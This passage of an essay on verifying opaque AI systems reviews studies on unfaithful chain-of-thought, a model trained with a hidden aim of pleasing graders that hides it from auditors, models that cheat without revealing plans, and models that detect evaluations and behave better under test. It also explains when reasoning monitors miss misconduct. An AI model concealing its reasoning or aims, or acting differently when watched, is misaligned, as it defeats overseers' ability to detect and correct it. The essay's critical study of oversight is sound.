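For some ideas, such as avoiding the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights might satisfy these conditions, so they chose the set whose weights had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. Each solution was a candidate "concept", meaning an idea that makes sense of a whole plan.

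Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, which nobody described to them at any stage.

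| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, drawing a black pawn forward, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, which made it worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural", but could follow them once they had seen the moves.

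The experiment is encouraging but small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5 per cent of the time (56 ÷ 1,024). Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. They ruled out this kind of general improvement in the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

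A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the test measured agreement with AlphaZero. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is beyond doubt. It would be a poor test of a system that selects job applicants, because people taught by the system might only be learning its prejudices.

### Proofs that need no account

Someone can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, that fully or partly solve 372 mathematical problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, reports that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, it does not matter whether the model could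 have explained its methods.

People still have to check that Lean has proved the right theorem. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean leaves out the word "positive". It looks right to a casual reader, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the equation holds when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. Lean would never accept a proof of that version, but a different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one whose proof Lean would accept.

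In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. The Xena blog's author had no reason to think that the other results would fail a careful check, but in November many had not had one. Checking can take considerable work. The formal statement of one famous classification theorem, which a different company's AI system has proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

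OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after posting them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code, but this is weak evidence for Lean because it reflects only one mistake. About 55 per cent of the papers had no code, so a single error that struck at random would have landed among them more often than not. The better argument for Lean is that it checks every step, so a wrong sign that breaks a proof would stop the code from passing. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

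A correct proof shows that an answer is right, but it is little evidence of how often the model succeeds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Without that figure, readers would have seen only the successes, as with the nurse who remembered being right about one patient. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. This doesn't weaken any of the proofs, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge how the model would do on their own problems.

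Few of the tasks people give an AI delegate can be fully checked by a program. A program can confirm that a travel assistant has booked a flight, but not that the traveller would have preferred it to the others.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give reviewers the explanation they want. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

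Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Some hints involved misconduct, such as using information that the model was told someone had obtained without authorisation. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

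Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They rewarded correct answers, hoping that the model would rely more on its written reasoning and so report that reasoning more fully. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

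*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes in its summary of the study that nobody had trained the models to hide anything from a monitor. The omissions are therefore not good evidence of deliberate concealment. A simpler explanation is that the reward depended on the answer, so the models had no incentive to mention the hint. Either way, a reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have been misled, much as New York's police supervisors were by stock phrases on a form.

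In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A person who did this might be taking credit for other people's help. Another possible explanation is that a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the puzzle, so the model has to address it in its working, while a helpful hint creates no conflict to address. The figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

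A model's written reasoning is more useful for monitoring when the model cannot do the task without it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often reveal a plan to cheat if the cheating takes many steps, but often leave it out if they can cheat directly. A monitor that reads the reasoning therefore has a fair chance of noticing a complicated fraud, but is less likely to notice that a model prefers applicants from certain schools, because the model can act on that preference in a single step.

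### Hidden aims and the wish to please a grader

A model might also leave out what it is trying to achieve, which is a larger omission than leaving out a hint. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases in the programs that grade language models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases. The model began to exploit the others too, which suggests it had acquired a general aim of pleasing the graders. It was reluctant to reveal this aim when asked directly.

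Four teams then audited the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

Rost argues that disclosure works against trade secrets but loses its force when a system can game its own evaluation. Rost is right that publishing a model's internals would not tell most people what it is aiming at. But access helped skilled auditors a great deal in this experiment, so an owner who refuses it may be withholding the best means of discovering a hidden aim. There were only four teams, so some of the benefit may have come from differences in the teams' abilities. The researchers also planted the aim using documents that an auditor could search for, and an aim that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

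Ordinary tests might never reveal whether a model is serving the user or only seeking a good grade, because it will behave the same way in both cases if the grader and the user want the same thing. To find out, reviewers have to set tasks on which the two want different things. Until they do, a long record of high grades is weak evidence that a system will serve its users when the grader wants something else.

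### Turning internal activity into text

If written reasoning can mislead, reviewers might do better to look inside the model. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that a complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are proving more practical. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its working systems are already based on these tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

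That caution seems right, because a translation of a model's internal activity can also be wrong. But unlike the model's own explanation, the translation does not depend on what the model writes. Researchers can measure its accuracy by giving a model a known aim, as Marks and colleagues did, and counting how often the translation reveals it. They also need to count how often the tool reports an aim in a model that does not have it, because a tool that flagged every model would find all the hidden aims without showing which models had them.

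### What is easier to test than in people

The conditions for learning a skill vary greatly by task. AlphaZero learned from games with clear results, and a model that writes proofs in Lean can find out immediately whether a proof passes. A model trained on graders' opinions also gets quick feedback, but only on what pleases graders. Reviewers should therefore expect more real skill in chess and mathematics than in tasks such as giving advice, where a model can be rewarded for sounding wise to a grader.

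Researchers can use existing methods to compare an AI system with beginners or a simple rule, and COMPAS did badly when they compared it with volunteers. Getting a large enough sample is much easier than with surgeons, because an AI system can work through several years' worth of cases in an afternoon.

Reviewers can also check a system's consistency by running the same case repeatedly, whereas they would have to wait for a human expert to forget the first answer. Better still, they can change only one detail. With a system that screens loan applications, they can change the applicant's race on a thousand forms and count how many decisions change, though they would also have to look for details that indicate race indirectly, such as an address. Nobody could rerun a New York street stop with a white pedestrian in place of a black one to see whether the officer would still have noticed a "furtive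 movement".

To check whether a system's explanation is sincere, reviewers can tell the system that different people will read its answer and see whether the explanation changes. Willingness to allow an outcome test is evidence about the company rather than the system, because the company decides whether to allow it. A lender that says its system's decisions are too complex to explain, and also refuses to let outsiders run a thousand test applications through it, deserves the same suspicion as an expert who rejects every test.

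### What is harder

Blind tests work only if the expert does not know which cases are tests, but Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Suppose, using invented figures, that a system breaks its instructions in 5 per cent of real tasks but only 0.1 per cent of tasks it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests. The measured rate would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.1 per cent, less than a quarter of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make reviewers more confident in this figure without making it more accurate.

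Companies can reduce this problem by hiding test cases among an AI delegate's ordinary tasks, as fingerprint laboratories can with their examiners. Companies can also review samples of the delegate's real work. Inspecting the delegate's internals may also help if it shows that the delegate is treating a case as a test.

Copies of a system share its mistakes. If a bank replaces 500 loan officers with one model, an applicant whom the model misjudges will get the same answer at every branch. The Victorian actuaries' warning about "uniform errors" applies more strongly here than it did to a legal interest rate. A second copy of the model is also a poor check on the first. Running a model ten times and taking the most common answer will remove some random mistakes, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Reviewers need a different model or, better, a person or a test that fails in different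 ways.

Even an excellent test record covers only the kind of task tested. If a system completes 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without a serious failure, reviewers can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate of serious failure on such tasks is below 0.3 per cent, since a system with that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.997^1,000) of completing them all. A system that handles a million tasks a day could still have nearly 3,000 serious failures a day. The result also applies only to the version tested, and a company may replace the model without changing the system's name.

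### Whether users' judgment is enough

Some philosophers think good users can make up for much of this uncertainty. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns to notice subtle signs of what the animal is about to do. Their main example is a military commander, who can learn over time when a system is reliable and when it is near its limits. She may also notice something that no rule anticipated, for instance that an enemy soldier who is a lawful target is unarmed and bathing.

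Their conditions are fairly strict, and the default is not to deploy an opaque system. The commander should consider it only if she would otherwise run out of the judgment she needs for other decisions, and if neither a more predictable system nor a capable colleague could take on some of the work. She must understand at least the basics of how the system works and what mistakes it might make. She should also limit what it can do, perhaps to shooting down incoming missiles in a certain area.

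Wood and Rebera are right that somebody always has to decide when to rely on a system, and that an explanation cannot make that decision for them. But their argument attributes the ineffable expertise to the user instead of the machine. They call the relevant abilities "uncodifiable" and stress that many good human traits cannot be quantified. Even if that is true, reviewers can still measure the results by asking users which of a system's answers they would overrule and comparing their choices with the correct answers.

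Such a test could easily surprise users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system is right in 90 cases out of 100. A user overrules it in 15 cases, six where it was wrong and nine where it was right. Even if the user corrects all six mistakes, the number of right answers falls from 90 to 87. The user would have done better to accept everything, but will probably remember the six corrections as proof of good judgment.

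Users can improve only if they find out quickly which answers were wrong. A commander may get that feedback in exercises but will get much less in a war. Wood and Rebera mention that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. This weakens their comparison with animal handling, since a handler's dog is not replaced every few weeks.

The commander also turns to the system when her judgment is about to falter, which is when she is least able to supervise it. Wood and Rebera recognise that tired people decide badly and that people tend to defer to machines. Their answer relies heavily on commanders knowing their own limits, but the officer selectors and clinicians who were confidently wrong suggest that many will not. Strict limits set in advance seem a better safeguard because they do not depend on her judgment at the time. They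 would also give the people the system might harm a definite standard to hold her to.

### Reviewers inside the companies

Users see little more than a system's outputs, while its developer can see the training data, internal tests and failures. Some companies now let outsiders see part of this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

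METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, shows what such access makes possible. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders could hardly have estimated this from Anthropic's released models.

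If the company decides whom to let in, a reviewer might also soften the report before the company redacts anything, because critics may not be invited back.

The company's reason for a redaction may well be sound, since a detailed account of how it trains its models would help competitors. But a company that wanted to conceal an awkward finding could give the same reason, and readers of the published version cannot tell whether it is true. A second reviewer, whom the company had not chosen, could read the full text in confidence and tell the public only whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion and whether the company had good reason to hide it.
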